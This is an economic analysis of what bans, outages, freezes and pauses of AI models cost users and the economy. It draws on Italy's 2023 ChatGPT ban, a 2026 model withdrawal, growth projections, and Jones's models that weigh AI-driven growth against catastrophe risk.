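Bonabi and colleagues also credit ChatGPT with a 9.6 percent increase in knowledge sharing, such as reviewing other people's code. The evidence is weak. Knowledge sharing did not fall significantly when Italians lost access to ChatGPT. After the access returned, it rose above its original level, even though Italians had only the same access as before.

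### Why the developer studies disagree

Bonabi and colleagues attribute their disagreement with Kreitmeir and Raschky's 2024 paper to their own longer study period, since software takes weeks to write. That can't be the whole explanation, because the largest drop in their weekly results, 7.9 percent, came in the first week of the ban, when Kreitmeir and Raschky found no overall effect. The two teams also used different comparison countries, measures of activity and definitions of inexperience.

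The 6.4 percent estimate also depends on the period before the ban used for comparison. Italian activity had fallen slightly relative to the other countries during the two months before the ban, though chance could explain the decline. Averaging the weekly estimates and comparing the ban with only the four weeks before it gives a fall of about 4 percent.

The teams disagree about which other chatbots Italians could use. Kreitmeir and Raschky state that Claude and Bard remained accessible. Bonabi and colleagues date Bard's European launch to July 2023 and Claude's to May 2024, which would mean Italians could use neither during the ban. GitHub Copilot, an AI tool for completing code, remained available. Output fell by 5.2 percent in projects that used languages Copilot fully supported and by 8.5 percent in projects that used other languages. Some developers may therefore have switched to Copilot,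 but the difference between the two declines is small enough to be due to chance.

For a month-long withdrawal, the 6.4 percent estimate is the best of the three because it covers the whole month. If a developer's work is worth €5,000 a month, the loss is €320, with a range of roughly €110 to €520. Sampling error alone therefore leaves it unclear whether a withdrawal that prevented €300 of expected harm per developer would pass a cost-benefit test. It is also uncertain whether the percentage applies to paid work, because all three studies used public projects, many of which people work on for free.

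### Share prices and analysts' forecasts

Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, compared 228 listed Italian companies with 228 similar companies elsewhere in Europe. They classed companies in the information sector and in professional, scientific and technical services as highly exposed to generative AI. During the ban, exposed Italian companies lost about 9 percent of their value relative to their European counterparts, after adjusting for the performance of less exposed companies.

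The Italian market as a whole did not react significantly to the ban or its end. WashU's *A cautionary tale* (2023), a press release from Bertomeu's university, nevertheless described the ban as harmful to businesses and the economy.

A 9 percent fall is far too large to be the cost of one month without a chatbot. A company with steady profits and a discount rate of 5 percent is worth about twenty years of profit, so losing all its profit for a month would reduce its value by about 0.4 percent. A 9 percent fall is equivalent to almost two years of profit. Investors may have expected years of tighter AI regulation, or the fall may have had other causes. The exposed companies' shares did not rebound in the two months after ChatGPT returned, which fits either explanation. The calculation also gave larger companies more weight, so news about a few of them could have affected the result.

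Even a precise estimate of lost share value would not measure the benefit that users lose, because share prices reflect expected profits, not what users gain. A student who loses a free AI tutor has no effect on any company's shares. Suppose 1,000 people use a chatbot to write simple contracts instead of paying a listed legal-services company €100 each. A ban would give the company back €100,000 in sales and raise its share price, even though its customers would be worse off.

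Such gains and losses could also cancel out across the market. Bertomeu and colleagues found that young and small companies lost about 7 percent relative to older and larger ones, and they suggest that the ban protected established companies from competition.

Their evidence on financial analysts measures work more directly. For each Italian company, they compared forecasts from analysts based in Italy with forecasts from analysts abroad, so news about the company affected both groups. During the ban, the analysts in Italy became 10.9 percent less likely to issue any forecast in a given month. *The impact of generative AI on information processing* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), the published version, adds that forecasts became less accurate. The effects were stronger for analysts whose earlier reports showed signs of AI use, which makes it more likely that losing ChatGPT was the cause.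 But it would be hard to put a price on what investors lost from fewer and less accurate forecasts.

### Outages

The Italian percentages are a poor guide to the effects of a withdrawal today because they all reflect 2023 models and habits. ChatGPT was four months old when the ban began, and developers mostly used it by typing questions into a chat window. GitHub (2026) describes Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 as designed to carry out long coding tasks autonomously. Losing a tool like that would interrupt much more of a developer's work.

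Service outages provide more recent evidence. Much of the research on them concerns financial markets, where activity is recorded minute by minute. *Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?* (Cheng, Lin and Zhao, 2025) found that share trading volume fell significantly during ChatGPT outages, especially for companies that had just released news, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Trading with ChatGPT* (2025). *GenAI-Induced Retail Herding* (He, 2026) found that retail investors' trading volume was 5.6 percent lower during outages and their number of trades was 6.3 percent lower.

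These results are good evidence that investors use ChatGPT, but investors who trade less are not necessarily worse off. Trading profits are also a poor measure of AI's value to society. *Generative AI and Asset Management* (Sheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) found that hedge funds using generative AI earned abnormal returns 3 to 5 percent a year higher than other hedge funds. It used outages to test whether AI was the cause. Much of that gain may have come at the expense of other investors, in which case a ban would mostly move money between investors.

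Outages also last only minutes or hours. Someone whose chatbot fails at eleven can often finish their work after lunch, so the drop in activity during the outage overstates the loss.

Other researchers have studied how people cope when they lose access to AI. *AI Downtime as Digital Disruption* examines Reddit discussions of a worldwide ChatGPT outage in December 2024 and describes a mix of emotional attachment, practical reliance and adaptation. *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (2026) is a diary study of knowledge workers who lost access to language models. Forum posts and diaries can help researchers decide what to measure, but they are not enough to estimate the loss across all users.

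### The June 2026 withdrawal

In June 2026 the US government caused a longer loss of access to much newer models. Anthropic had offered Mythos 5 to only a few customers because of cybersecurity fears, and that month it widely released a limited version, Fable 5 (AP, *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline*, 2026). On June 12, three days after Fable 5 reached GitHub's customers, the government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic said it had to disable both models for every customer to comply (*Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, 2026). Fable 5 returned worldwide on July 1 (Bove, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, 2026).

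Users lost much less than they would if all AI were withdrawn. Anthropic's other models stayed available, including Opus 4.8, so most customers could go back to what they had been using a few days earlier. For them, the order was more like a freeze, so an estimate of their loss would have helped in judging a freeze.

Researchers do not appear to have published any measurement of the effect on users. A difference-in-differences study would have been difficult because no country kept general access. Amazon's cloud business said Anthropic had asked it to revoke access for "all users in all regions", according to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access*. Three days was also too short for most people to build Fable 5 into their work.

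Anthropic and the companies that resell its models probably have the records needed to look for an effect. They could have compared customers who moved much of their work to Fable 5 in those three days with similar customers who moved little. Useful measures would be the number of tasks each group finished after June 12, the attempts and corrections each task took, and the number of customers who switched to a competitor. Some organizations also seem to have regained access early. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reported on June 30 that the department had authorized release to specific trusted partners. But these partners were probably unlike ordinary customers.

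The restored product differed slightly from the original. A new safety filter might block some harmless requests (Montti, 2026, *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 Is Back With New Usage Limits And Safeguards*). Subscribers could spend up to half of their weekly usage limit on Fable 5 until July 7, after which they needed usage credits (The News International, 2026, *Fable 5 returns*). These changes complicate a comparison of June with July, but the credits put a price on using Fable 5. Anyone who bought them while an older model was included in their subscription must have expected the improvement to be worth at least what they paid.

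Even with good records, the effect might have been too small to detect. As a rule of thumb, a study can reliably detect effects of at least 2.8 times its standard error. Bonabi and colleagues had a standard error of about 2 percentage points with 88,022 developers, so they could reliably detect effects of about 6 percent or more. If Fable 5 made developers 3 percent more productive than Opus 4.8 did, a study with the same precision would probably fail to detect it.

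### From one month in Italy to a year without AI

The 6.4 percent loss in Italy is an average over all developers, including those who had never used ChatGPT and those who evaded the ban. If 40 percent of Italian developers used ChatGPT and a quarter of those users evaded the ban without losing output, then 30 percent of developers lost access, and their output must have fallen by 6.4 ÷ 0.30 = 21 percent. If 80 percent of developers use AI today and none could evade a withdrawal, the same loss per user would reduce average output by 17 percent. The true shares are unknown, and the loss per user could be much larger now because today's AI is far more capable.

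People who evade a withdrawal can still cause harm with AI, so evasion reduces the safety benefit as well as the cost. A government that uses Italy's figures to estimate the cost of a withdrawal should not assume that the withdrawal would prevent all the harm.

Italy's ban was also local, so it put Italian companies at a disadvantage to foreign competitors, which a worldwide withdrawal would not do. But Italians could still buy software written abroad with ChatGPT's help, and a worldwide withdrawal would take that away too.

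Adapting may also be harder now than in 2023. Kreitmeir and Raschky cite evidence that ChatGPT reduced activity on Stack Overflow, a forum where programmers answer each other's questions. Developers who lost AI today might find fewer recent answers there than Italian developers could in 2023, when the forum was still fairly busy. A long withdrawal would, however, give people time and reason to revive it.

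Over a year, people would recover part of their loss by hiring, retraining and finding other tools, but they would also miss a year of improvements in AI. Suppose AI is worth $1,000 a month to a company when a withdrawal begins, and better models would have raised that value steadily to $1,600 by the twelfth month. Suppose also that adaptation gradually recovers up to $500 a month.

| | First month | Twelfth month | Whole year |
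|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the AI the company would have had | $1,000 | $1,600 | $15,600 |
| Recovered through adaptation | $0 | $500 | $3,000 |
| Loss | $1,000 | $1,100 | $12,600 |

Multiplying the first month's loss by twelve gives $12,000, which is close to the right answer only because adaptation and lost improvements nearly cancel. Comparing the company with its own past would give $9,000, because that comparison omits the lost improvements. A difference-in-differences study would include them if companies in the comparison country kept getting better models.

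If AI improved faster, so that it would have been worth $3,000 a month by the end of the year, the loss would be $21,000. A withdrawal that prevented $15,000 of expected harm would then fail a cost-benefit test that it passes at the slower rate, even though the first month's loss is the same in both cases.

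## Projections of what a delay to future AI would cost

Economists can watch what happens when people lose a tool they already use. A freeze withholds models that do not exist yet, so an analyst has to project AI's yearly benefits twice, once with the freeze and once without it, and add up the gap:

cost of delay = sum over all years of (benefit without the delay − benefit with it) ÷ (1 + *r*)^*t*

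Here *t* is the number of years from now and *r* is the discount rate, which gives later losses less weight. At 3 percent, a loss of $100 in ten years counts as $74 today.

Suppose stronger models would raise AI's annual benefits by $30 billion each year, and a government freezes them for one year. The shortfall in annual benefits grows steadily from zero to $30 billion, so users lose $15 billion in total during the freeze. The rest of the cost depends on what happens after the freeze ends.

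| After a one-year freeze | Total cost, undiscounted | At 3 percent | At 7 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers catch up within a year | $30 billion | $29 billion | $27 billion |
| AI stays a year behind until its growth ends in year ten | $300 billion | $252 billion | $204 billion |
| AI stays a year behind and its growth never ends | No limit | $985 billion | $415 billion |

The freeze and the first-year loss are the same in every row. An analyst who knew that loss exactly could still be wrong about the total by a factor of more than thirty.

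Economists often assume that lost progress is never made up, because new technologies build on older ones. Clancy's *A little progress is worth a trillion dollars* compares a year of faster progress to a runner who sprints briefly, returns to the old pace and stays ahead. If American growth rose from 2 to 2.1 percent for a single year, income per person would be about $90 a year higher from then on. Over the average American's remaining 25 working years, and across 340 million people, the gain would total $765 billion.

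The same arithmetic gives the loss from a freeze that lowers growth by 0.1 percentage points for one year. But if the economy caught up after two years, the loss would be about $61 billion. Clancy was not writing about AI, and a halt that developers expect may differ from ordinary slow progress, because they know what they will build next and can prepare for it.

### What a freeze could have taken from chatbot users

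Projections can start from the growth measured in the chatbot surveys, where the annual surplus rose by $56 billion between July 2025 and March 2026. Brynjolfsson and colleagues divide such changes into three parts: the original number of users times the change in value per user, the original value per user times the change in the number of users, and the interaction of the two changes.

The middle column below applies this to the published figures of 98.78 million users at $98 a month in 2025 and 115.33 million at $124.50 in 2026. The right-hand column uses $106 for 2026, which is roughly what the value would have been if both surveys had ignored any valuation above $400.

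| Part of the rise in annual surplus | Published figures | Same $400 cap |
|---|---|---|
| Higher value per user | $31.4 billion | $9.5 billion |
| More users | $19.5 billion | $19.5 billion |
| Higher value to the additional users | $5.3 billion | $1.6 billion |
| Total | $56.1 billion | $30.5 billion |

A freeze would have left the existing chatbots available, so most of the new users could still have joined. Some may have joined only because of a newer model, but most of the $19.5 billion would have remained.

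That leaves $37 billion on the published figures, or $11 billion with the same cap. A freeze would have prevented only part of either amount, because AI can become more valuable to someone using the same model as they learn what to ask it, their employer connects it to the company's files, or the provider raises the limit on free questions. Nobody has measured how much of the rise came from stronger models. If half of it did and growth was steady over the eight months, a freeze would have been costing users $8 billion to $28 billion a year by the end of its first year. The loss during that year would have been half as much, $4 billion to $14 billion, because it would have grown steadily from zero. Caoui's comparison of the models themselves gave a higher figure, $44 billion to $63 billion a year after twelve months.

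By July 2026, the value per user that Brynjolfsson and colleagues measured had fallen slightly, even though companies had kept releasing stronger models. On a simple reading, a freeze that began in March would have cost nothing by July.

That reading is too strong, because newcomers may have pulled the average down. If the 115 million existing users still valued AI at $124.50 a month and 15 million newcomers valued it at $60, the average would be $117 and the annual total would be $183 billion, which matches the July estimate. The difference could also be due to chance. Each survey's average has a standard error of about $7, based on a rough calculation from the number of people who saw each offer, so two surveys could easily differ by $15 with no real change. The rise from $98 to $106 could be due to chance too. The surveys are good evidence that millions more people now use AI, but weak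 evidence on whether better models have made it more valuable to each user.

### When computing power keeps growing

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models how an AI company divides its chips among serving customers, building stronger AI and making it safer. The paper covers a period that begins when AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when it outperforms top human experts at almost every intellectual task. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months. The company puts 50 percent of its computing power into capability research, 5 percent into safety research and 45 percent into serving customers.

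The value of the services that customers receive in a month is:

value of services = √(model quality × computing power that serves customers)

Quality rises tenfold over the period. The service's value to a customer grows with the square root of their computing power, so doubling that power makes the service worth only about 41 percent more.

Under Gan's policies, a company first moves all its computing power to safety research for some months, then follows its original development path, the same number of months late. The table compares two versions, both designed to keep the monthly risk of catastrophe under a ceiling. Only the cautious version, which has the longer delay, still keeps the risk under the ceiling if safety research is about 30 percent less productive than Gan's central assumption.

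| | Full speed | Cautious policy | Cheaper policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months with all computing power in safety | 0 | 12 | 7.5 |
| Capability research's share afterwards | 50% | 12.5% | 21% |
| Safety research's share afterwards | 5% | 87.5% | 40% |
| Customers' share afterwards | 45% | 0% | 39% |
| Most capable AI arrives | Month 18 | Month 30 | Month 25.5 |
| Service value lost over two years | | 100% | 52% |
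| Service value lost over five years | | 13% | 4.1% |

Catching up is easy in this model because the company's computing power doubles every six months, whatever the policy. After a year it has four times as much, so research that needed half of its computing power at the start needs only an eighth. The company can use the rest for safety, customers or faster research. Under Gan's equations, a company that stopped capability research for a year at the start, then resumed it with the usual 50 percent of its computing power, would finish about five months late instead of twelve.

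The same growth explains why customers lose only 13 percent of the five-year value despite having no service for 30 of the 60 months. If every month were worth the same, they would lose half. But by the end of the fifth year, a month of service at full speed is worth about 100 times as much as it was at the start, and more than half of the five-year total comes in that last year, when the cautious company is back on its original path. If AI services grow more slowly than this, the percentage loss will be larger. Customers who care mainly about the next two years lose all the service they would have had in that period.

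These percentages cannot be multiplied by the $183 billion from the surveys, because that figure is the value of today's AI to its users for one year, while the model's total consists mostly of services far beyond today's. Gan also says that the magnitudes are judgments, not estimates. The 18-month period comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and the tenfold rise in quality and the growth rate of computing power are illustrative. Growth in computing power is the assumption most likely to fail under a real freeze. Investors might order fewer chips if companies could not use them to train new models, and the company would then have less computing power for catching up after the freeze.

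The loss from a delay also depends on whether the chips that capability research no longer needs at the end of the period can serve customers. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) examines this question. If the chips can serve customers at once, customers' share of compute rises from 45 to 95 percent, and a month of service becomes about 45 percent more valuable. Each month of delay then postpones this increase as well as the better model. If the chips are unsuitable for serving customers, the loss is much smaller. The five-year losses in the table exclude the increase because they are calculated with customers' share returning to 45 percent.

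### $112 trillion of lost revenue

McCluskey (2026), in *Financial costs of an AI pause*, reaches a far larger number, a present value of about $112 trillion for the AI revenue lost by 2040. The projection assumes that an international agency restricts AI development for two years from the start of 2028, slowing progress to a fifth of its usual speed. McCluskey, an investor, wanted to know how a pause would affect share prices and how much political opposition it would meet.

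Without a pause, AI revenue grows from $930 billion in 2027 to $201 trillion in 2040, more than six times current US GDP. With a two-year pause, it reaches $26 trillion in 2040. The yearly differences total $543 trillion before discounting. Less than $2 trillion of that falls during the pause, and nearly 90 percent falls between 2036 and 2040.

The loss keeps growing because McCluskey assumes that regulation continues after the pause and holds progress to half its unrestricted rate. The projected loss therefore comes from both the pause and the decade of slower development that follows. The totals are very different under other assumptions about what happens after the pause, even if McCluskey's figures for the path without a pause stay the same.

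| After the pause | Lost revenue, 2028 to 2040, undiscounted | Share of revenue without a pause |
|---|---|---|
| Progress continues at half the unrestricted rate | $543 trillion | 83% |
| Revenue follows its original path two years late | $342 trillion | 52% |
| Revenue is back on its original path from 2032 | $8 trillion | 1% |

In percentage terms, McCluskey's projected loss is larger than Gan's losses of 13 and 4.1 percent, mainly because the two differ on what happens after the pause. Capability has a maximum in Gan's model, so a late company eventually reaches it and customers lose nothing more. In McCluskey's projection, AI never stops improving, and the restricted path falls further behind every year. Gan also assumes that computing power keeps growing throughout, while McCluskey expects a 90 percent cut in spending on training. Their different time horizons do not explain the gap,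 since McCluskey's pause loses 60 percent of revenue even in the first five years.

A few of McCluskey's numbers are hard to reconcile. The model's output lists an "implied" fall of $840 trillion in the market value of AI companies, but their listed value before the pause is only $37 trillion, and the projected fall in the American stock market is $20 trillion. McCluskey describes the assumed economic growth, which reaches 30 percent a year by 2040, as closer to what investors might believe in 2028 than to a forecast.

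Even an accurate revenue forecast would not measure welfare. Suppose a company pays $100 for AI to do a job, and the electricity, chips and staff cost the provider $70. Without AI, the company would pay a contractor $130, and the contractor could earn the same elsewhere. Banning the AI removes $100 of revenue, but society loses only the extra cost of doing the job, $130 − $70 = $60. If nobody could do the job without AI and it was worth $1,000 to the company, the ban would remove the same $100 of revenue, but the loss would be $930. One reader of McCluskey's article objected on similar grounds that McCluskey seemed to confuse the market with the economy, since money that leaves AI shares goes into the next-best investment.

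McCluskey's projection illustrates why the date of a pause matters. *AI risks are not fundamentally unique* makes the general argument that if AI comes to drive most economic growth, halting it will eventually mean halting most growth. A freeze in 2035 could then cost far more than the same freeze today. The argument depends on AI becoming able to replace human labor widely, so it is little help in estimating the cost of a freeze before then.

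### Output at work

The chatbot surveys leave out most of what employers and their customers gain from AI. Forecasts of that gain usually follow a formula that the economist Daron Acemoglu used in 2024:

productivity gain = share of the economy's tasks that AI could affect × share of those where companies use it × average cost saving × labor's share of output

The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares Acemoglu's inputs with those of Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel and with three scenarios from *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026). Productivity here means output from a given amount of labor and capital.

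| | Tasks affected | Of those, AI in use | Cost saving | Labor's share | Productivity gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 20% | 23% | 27% | 53.5% | 0.66% in ten years |
| Aghion and Bunel | 60% | 50% | 40% | 57% | 6.8% in ten years |
| Korinek and colleagues, modest | 20% | 20% | 0.30 | 60% | 0.7% in six years |
| Korinek and colleagues, substantial | 30% | 40% | 0.45 | 60% | 3.1% in six years |
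| Korinek and colleagues, extreme | 50% | 60% | 0.80 | 60% | 13.4% in six years |

Korinek and colleagues express cost savings as falls in the logarithm of cost. Aghion and Bunel's result is ten times Acemoglu's, though none of their inputs is more than three times his, because the formula multiplies the inputs.

Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026) reports three scenarios from Korinek's team at Anthropic, which sells AI. The scenarios imply that American GDP in 2030 will be 1.6, 8.3 or 32 percent larger than it would be without AI.

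If the gain in each scenario built up evenly over six years in an economy of $30.6 trillion, about the size of America's today, a one-year delay would cost about $80 billion in 2030 in the modest scenario, $420 billion in the substantial one and $1.6 trillion in the extreme one. These are annual losses that would last until the economy caught up.

Even these figures overstate what a freeze would take away, because much of the gain comes from companies adopting models that already exist. According to BMO Economics, the research arm of a Canadian bank, Anthropic's researchers estimated in November 2025 that models available then could raise labor productivity growth by 1.8 percentage points a year. They later cut this to between 1.0 and 1.2 points. If they are right, a very large gain would remain under a freeze. The Congressional Budget Office expects generative AI to add only about 0.1 points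 a year to productivity growth over the next decade, so by its forecast a freeze would delay only a small gain.

Official statistics do not yet show which forecast is closer. Imas saw signs of AI in the aggregate data in March 2026. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), economists at the Federal Reserve, were less convinced. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, they judged that AI's effect on national productivity was still small and that the recent rise in productivity growth probably had causes that predate generative AI, though they expect large and lasting effects eventually. The clearest sign so far is in the information sector, where productivity has grown much faster than usual since generative AI arrived (St. Louis Fed, *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector*, 2026). That sector both makes and uses AI, so its growth is a poor guide to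 what other industries will gain.

In *AI, Productivity, and Work*, Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed American executives, who reported gains from AI and expected larger ones. The gains they perceived were larger than the measured gains, and seemed to come mainly from innovation and higher demand for their companies' products, and less from cutting costs. Higher demand for one company can mean lower demand for its competitor, so adding up the executives' answers could overstate the gain to the economy.

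An analyst who adds any of these estimates to the chatbot surplus also risks counting some benefits twice. Suppose a freelance designer earns an extra $100 a month by using AI, and would therefore want at least $100 to give it up. That $100 is included in both the survey result and GDP. If an employee does the same work faster and the employer keeps the profit, the gain is included only in GDP, because the employee has no reason to ask for compensation for the employer's loss.

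Brynjolfsson and colleagues did not ask how much of each person's valuation came from work. Until a survey measures this, the analyst can report a range. For example, if the freeze would cost users $20 billion and reduce output by $80 billion, the combined loss would range from $80 billion, if the users' loss is entirely lost earnings, to $100 billion, if the two losses do not overlap. The overlap matters little when one estimate is many times the other, as in the substantial and extreme scenarios.

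The choice of AI scenario affects these projections much more than any refinement of the surveys or price indices would. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* compares forecasts of American GDP under different assumptions about AI and finds that they differ by nearly a quadrillion dollars (a thousand trillion) by 2035.

### Science and medicine

Carollo and colleagues believe AI is already speeding up research. Their examples include the solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous mathematical question about how fluids move, and AlphaFold, an AI system for protein research. The benefits of this research reach people slowly, so early productivity figures don't include them, and neither do the surveys.

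Clancy offers a way to estimate the scale of the health effects. American life expectancy has long risen by about 0.1 years every year. If medical progress were 5 percent faster for one year, each person would gain another 0.005 years, or 1.8 days. The US health department values a year of life at between $282,000 and $1.5 million, based on the value of a statistical life (VSL). At the low value, 1.8 days are worth $1,410 a person, or $479 billion for 340 million Americans. At the high value, the total is about $2.6 trillion.

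A freeze that slowed medical progress by 5 percent for a year would cost the same amounts if researchers never made up the lost time. Those amounts are larger than any estimate of what a one-year freeze would cost chatbot users. But the 5 percent is Clancy's illustration, unrelated to AI. No published study appears to estimate how much more slowly medicine would advance with this year's models than with next year's.

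Delaying a model by a year can delay a medicine by less than a year. Suppose a company needs two years to find a promising molecule with today's AI, and eight more to test it and win approval. A stronger model would halve the search time. If that model is released today, the medicine reaches patients in nine years. If a freeze delays the model by a year, the company completes half of the search with the old model in that year, then finishes the other half in six months with the new one. Patients get the medicine after nine and a half years, six months later than they would have without the freeze.

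The medicine's delay could also be shorter or longer than six months. If the company would have had to wait for a place in a hospital's trial program anyway, the freeze may not delay the medicine at all. Medicines already in trials would not be delayed either, unless the stronger model could improve the trials. But if today's AI could never have found the molecule, the company makes no progress during the freeze and the medicine arrives a full year late.

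Suppose the medicine would give patients 10,000 extra years of life for every year it was on sale. Losing six months of sales would cost $1.4 billion at the health department's low value, or about $1.1 billion after nine years of discounting at 3 percent. At the high value, the discounted loss is about $5.7 billion. An analyst adding this to the cost of a freeze would need to know how many such medicines the next model would help find, and how much of each search researchers could have completed without it.

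## Models that weigh AI's benefits against catastrophe

A large enough error in the estimate of AI's benefits can reverse a safety decision. How large the error must be depends on how much the safety measure would reduce the risk of catastrophe and how much wealth people would trade for a better chance of survival.

### How much risk faster growth is worth

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, imagines an AI that makes the economy grow unusually fast but could kill everyone. Society chooses how many years to run it. If consumption grows at a rate *g* and the annual risk of extinction is δ, then after *T* years:

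consumption per person = today's consumption × e^(*gT*)

chance of survival = e^(−δ*T*)

expected welfare = chance of survival × *u*(*c*)

Here *u*(*c*) is the utility, or wellbeing, a person gets from consuming *c*. To simplify the calculation, Jones assumes that people face the whole risk at the start and that survivors then consume the final amount every year.

Running the AI for one more year costs δ × *u*(*c*), the chance of losing everything. It adds *g* × *c* × *u*′(*c*), where *u*′(*c*) is the utility of an extra dollar. Society should keep going until the two are equal:

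*u*(*c*) ÷ (*c* × *u*′(*c*)) = *g* ÷ δ

The left side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. For the average American it is about 6, since a year of life is worth around $250,000 and consumption is around $40,000. With 10 percent growth and a 1 percent annual risk, the right side is 10. Society should therefore run the AI until a year of life is worth ten years of consumption.

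Life gets more valuable as people get richer, because they have more to lose and an extra dollar matters less to them. How fast its value rises depends on the curvature of utility, which measures how fast the benefit of extra consumption falls.

With log utility (a curvature of 1), the value of a year of life rises one-for-one with the logarithm of consumption. For that value to rise from 6 to 10, consumption must grow by a factor of e^4, or about 55, which takes 40 years. The total risk over that period is 1 − e^(−0.40), or about 33 percent.

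With a curvature of 2, the value of a year of life is 7*c* − 1, where *c* is consumption as a multiple of today's. This value reaches 10 when consumption is 1.57 times today's (11 ÷ 7). Consumption takes 4.5 years to grow that much, and the total risk over those years is 4 percent.

Applying the same formulas to an AI that doubles growth to 20 percent gives the bottom row of this table.

| Growth with AI | Log utility | Curvature of 2 |
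|---|---|---|
| 10% a year | 40 years, 33% total risk | 4.5 years, 4% total risk |
| 20% a year | 70 years, 50% total risk | 5.5 years, 5% total risk |

With a curvature of 2, doubling the growth rate to 20 percent hardly changes the risk worth taking. Society should then keep using AI until consumption is three times today's level instead of 1.57 times, but because growth is faster, this takes only one more year. No growth rate would justify a total risk above about 5.4 percent.

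The size of the benefit matters more when deciding whether to start at all. Starting is worthwhile only if growth is more than six times the annual risk, so at 10 percent growth the limit is a risk of 1.7 percent a year. If the risk is 2 percent at that growth rate, society should never switch the AI on, whichever curvature is right. Overestimating growth by a factor of two has the same effect on this decision as underestimating the risk by a factor of two. Jones describes the 1 and 2 percent risk figures as made up, and experts disagree about the risk by far more than a factor of two.

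The limit also differs between people. With a curvature of 2, someone who consumes half as much as the average American values a year of life at only 2.5 years of consumption, and would start the AI at an annual risk of up to 4 percent.

### Longer lives

In a second model, Jones lets AI reduce deaths as well as raise consumption. Society faces a one-time risk of extinction when it adopts the AI. If society survives, growth rises permanently from 2 to 10 percent a year.

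With a curvature of 2, a person's utility each year is 7 − 1/*c*. Jones discounts the future by 1 percent a year and assumes that another 1 percent of people die each year, which makes 2 percent in all. Total welfare is then:

without AI: 7 ÷ 0.02 − 1 ÷ (0.02 + 0.02) = 325

with AI: 7 ÷ 0.02 − 1 ÷ (0.02 + 0.10) = 341.7

Adopting the AI is worthwhile if the chance of survival times 341.7 is more than 325, so the risk must be below 4.9 percent. Even infinite consumption would raise the 341.7 only to 350 and the maximum acceptable risk to 7.1 percent.

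If the AI also halves the death rate, to 0.5 percent a year, welfare with AI rises to 458 and the limit to 29 percent. Jones explains that longer lives and extinction risk are "in the same units", because both change people's chances of being alive. The value of extra consumption falls much faster than the value of extra years of life.

On the same formulas, even a much smaller medical gain, which lowers the death rate by only a tenth (from 1 percent to 0.9 percent), raises the limit to 9.7 percent, more than infinite consumption does. AI's effect on how long people live could therefore matter more to this decision than its effect on consumption, but chatbot surveys, price indices and browsing records don't measure gains in lifespan.

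Part of the gain in Jones's model comes from population growth, which is permanently faster because fewer people die while the birth rate stays the same. With very little discounting, the larger population in the distant future carries enormous weight, so Jones finds that halving the death rate would justify about a 90 percent risk of catastrophe. Someone who cares only about people alive today has no reason to accept that figure.

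### The break-even risk for a year without chatbots

Both models address whether to use a dangerous AI at all. For a safety measure that lasts a year, an analyst can use the forgone benefit to calculate the smallest reduction in risk that would justify the measure.

US agencies value a statistical life (VSL) at around $10 million, according to Jones (2025), in *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?*. For 340 million Americans, lowering the chance that everyone dies by 1 in 20,000 is worth:

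340 million × $10 million ÷ 20,000 = $170 billion

That is almost exactly the $172 billion a year that American users gained from chatbots in the March 2026 survey. Withdrawing every chatbot for a year would therefore break even if it cut the risk of everyone in the country dying by about 1 in 20,000, or 0.005 percentage points. Each person would give up about $500 of benefits to avoid a 1 in 20,000 chance of death.

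The next table does the same for other estimates of what a safety measure would cost.

| Foregone benefit | Amount | Break-even cut in risk |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot users' loss in the first year of a freeze, low estimate | $4 billion | 1 in 850,000 |
| The same, high estimate | $14 billion | 1 in 240,000 |
| Year-long withdrawal, counting valuations up to $500 a month | $172 billion | 1 in 20,000 |
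| Lost output in 2030 from a one-year delay, "substantial" scenario | $420 billion | 1 in 8,100 |
| Medical progress 5 percent slower for a year, low value of a life-year | $479 billion | 1 in 7,100 |
| Year-long withdrawal, counting valuations up to $10,000 a month | $1.3 trillion | 1 in 2,600 |

The amounts differ by a factor of more than 300, but many people could decide without knowing which is right. In every row, someone should support a measure they think would cut the risk by 1 in 1,000 and oppose one they think would cut it by 1 in a million. A better estimate of the benefits would help only people whose view of the risk reduction lies in between.

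Jones uses 1 percent as a cautious estimate of the total risk over about a decade. If that is right, a year-long withdrawal would have to remove one two-hundredth of the risk to justify losing $172 billion. Jones also cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question. At 5 percent, the withdrawal would have to remove one thousandth of the risk.

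The $172 billion figure omits firms' profits and the effects of any slowdown in science, so the full benefit lost in a withdrawal is higher. But the table also counts only American lives, and a catastrophe that killed every American would probably kill many other people too.

### How much safety the money buys

The break-even figures don't show whether any measure can achieve such a reduction. Jones's 2025 paper addresses this in an analysis of how much the United States should spend on reducing the risk. One benchmark is the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up nearly 4 percent of GDP in response to a mortality risk of around 0.3 percent. At a VSL of $10 million, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 a person, more than annual GDP per person ($85,000).

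People would pay that much only if it removed the whole risk. In Jones's baseline case, spending can remove at most half of a 1 percent risk, and spending a full year's GDP would lower the risk to 0.75 percent. Jones calculates that the country should still spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years.

This result does not fit the paper's other figures. Ten years of such spending comes to 158 percent of a year's GDP, but Jones estimates that removing the entire avoidable half of the risk is worth only 60 percent. The model's units appear to be mismatched, with the benefit measured in years of consumption and the cost in decades.

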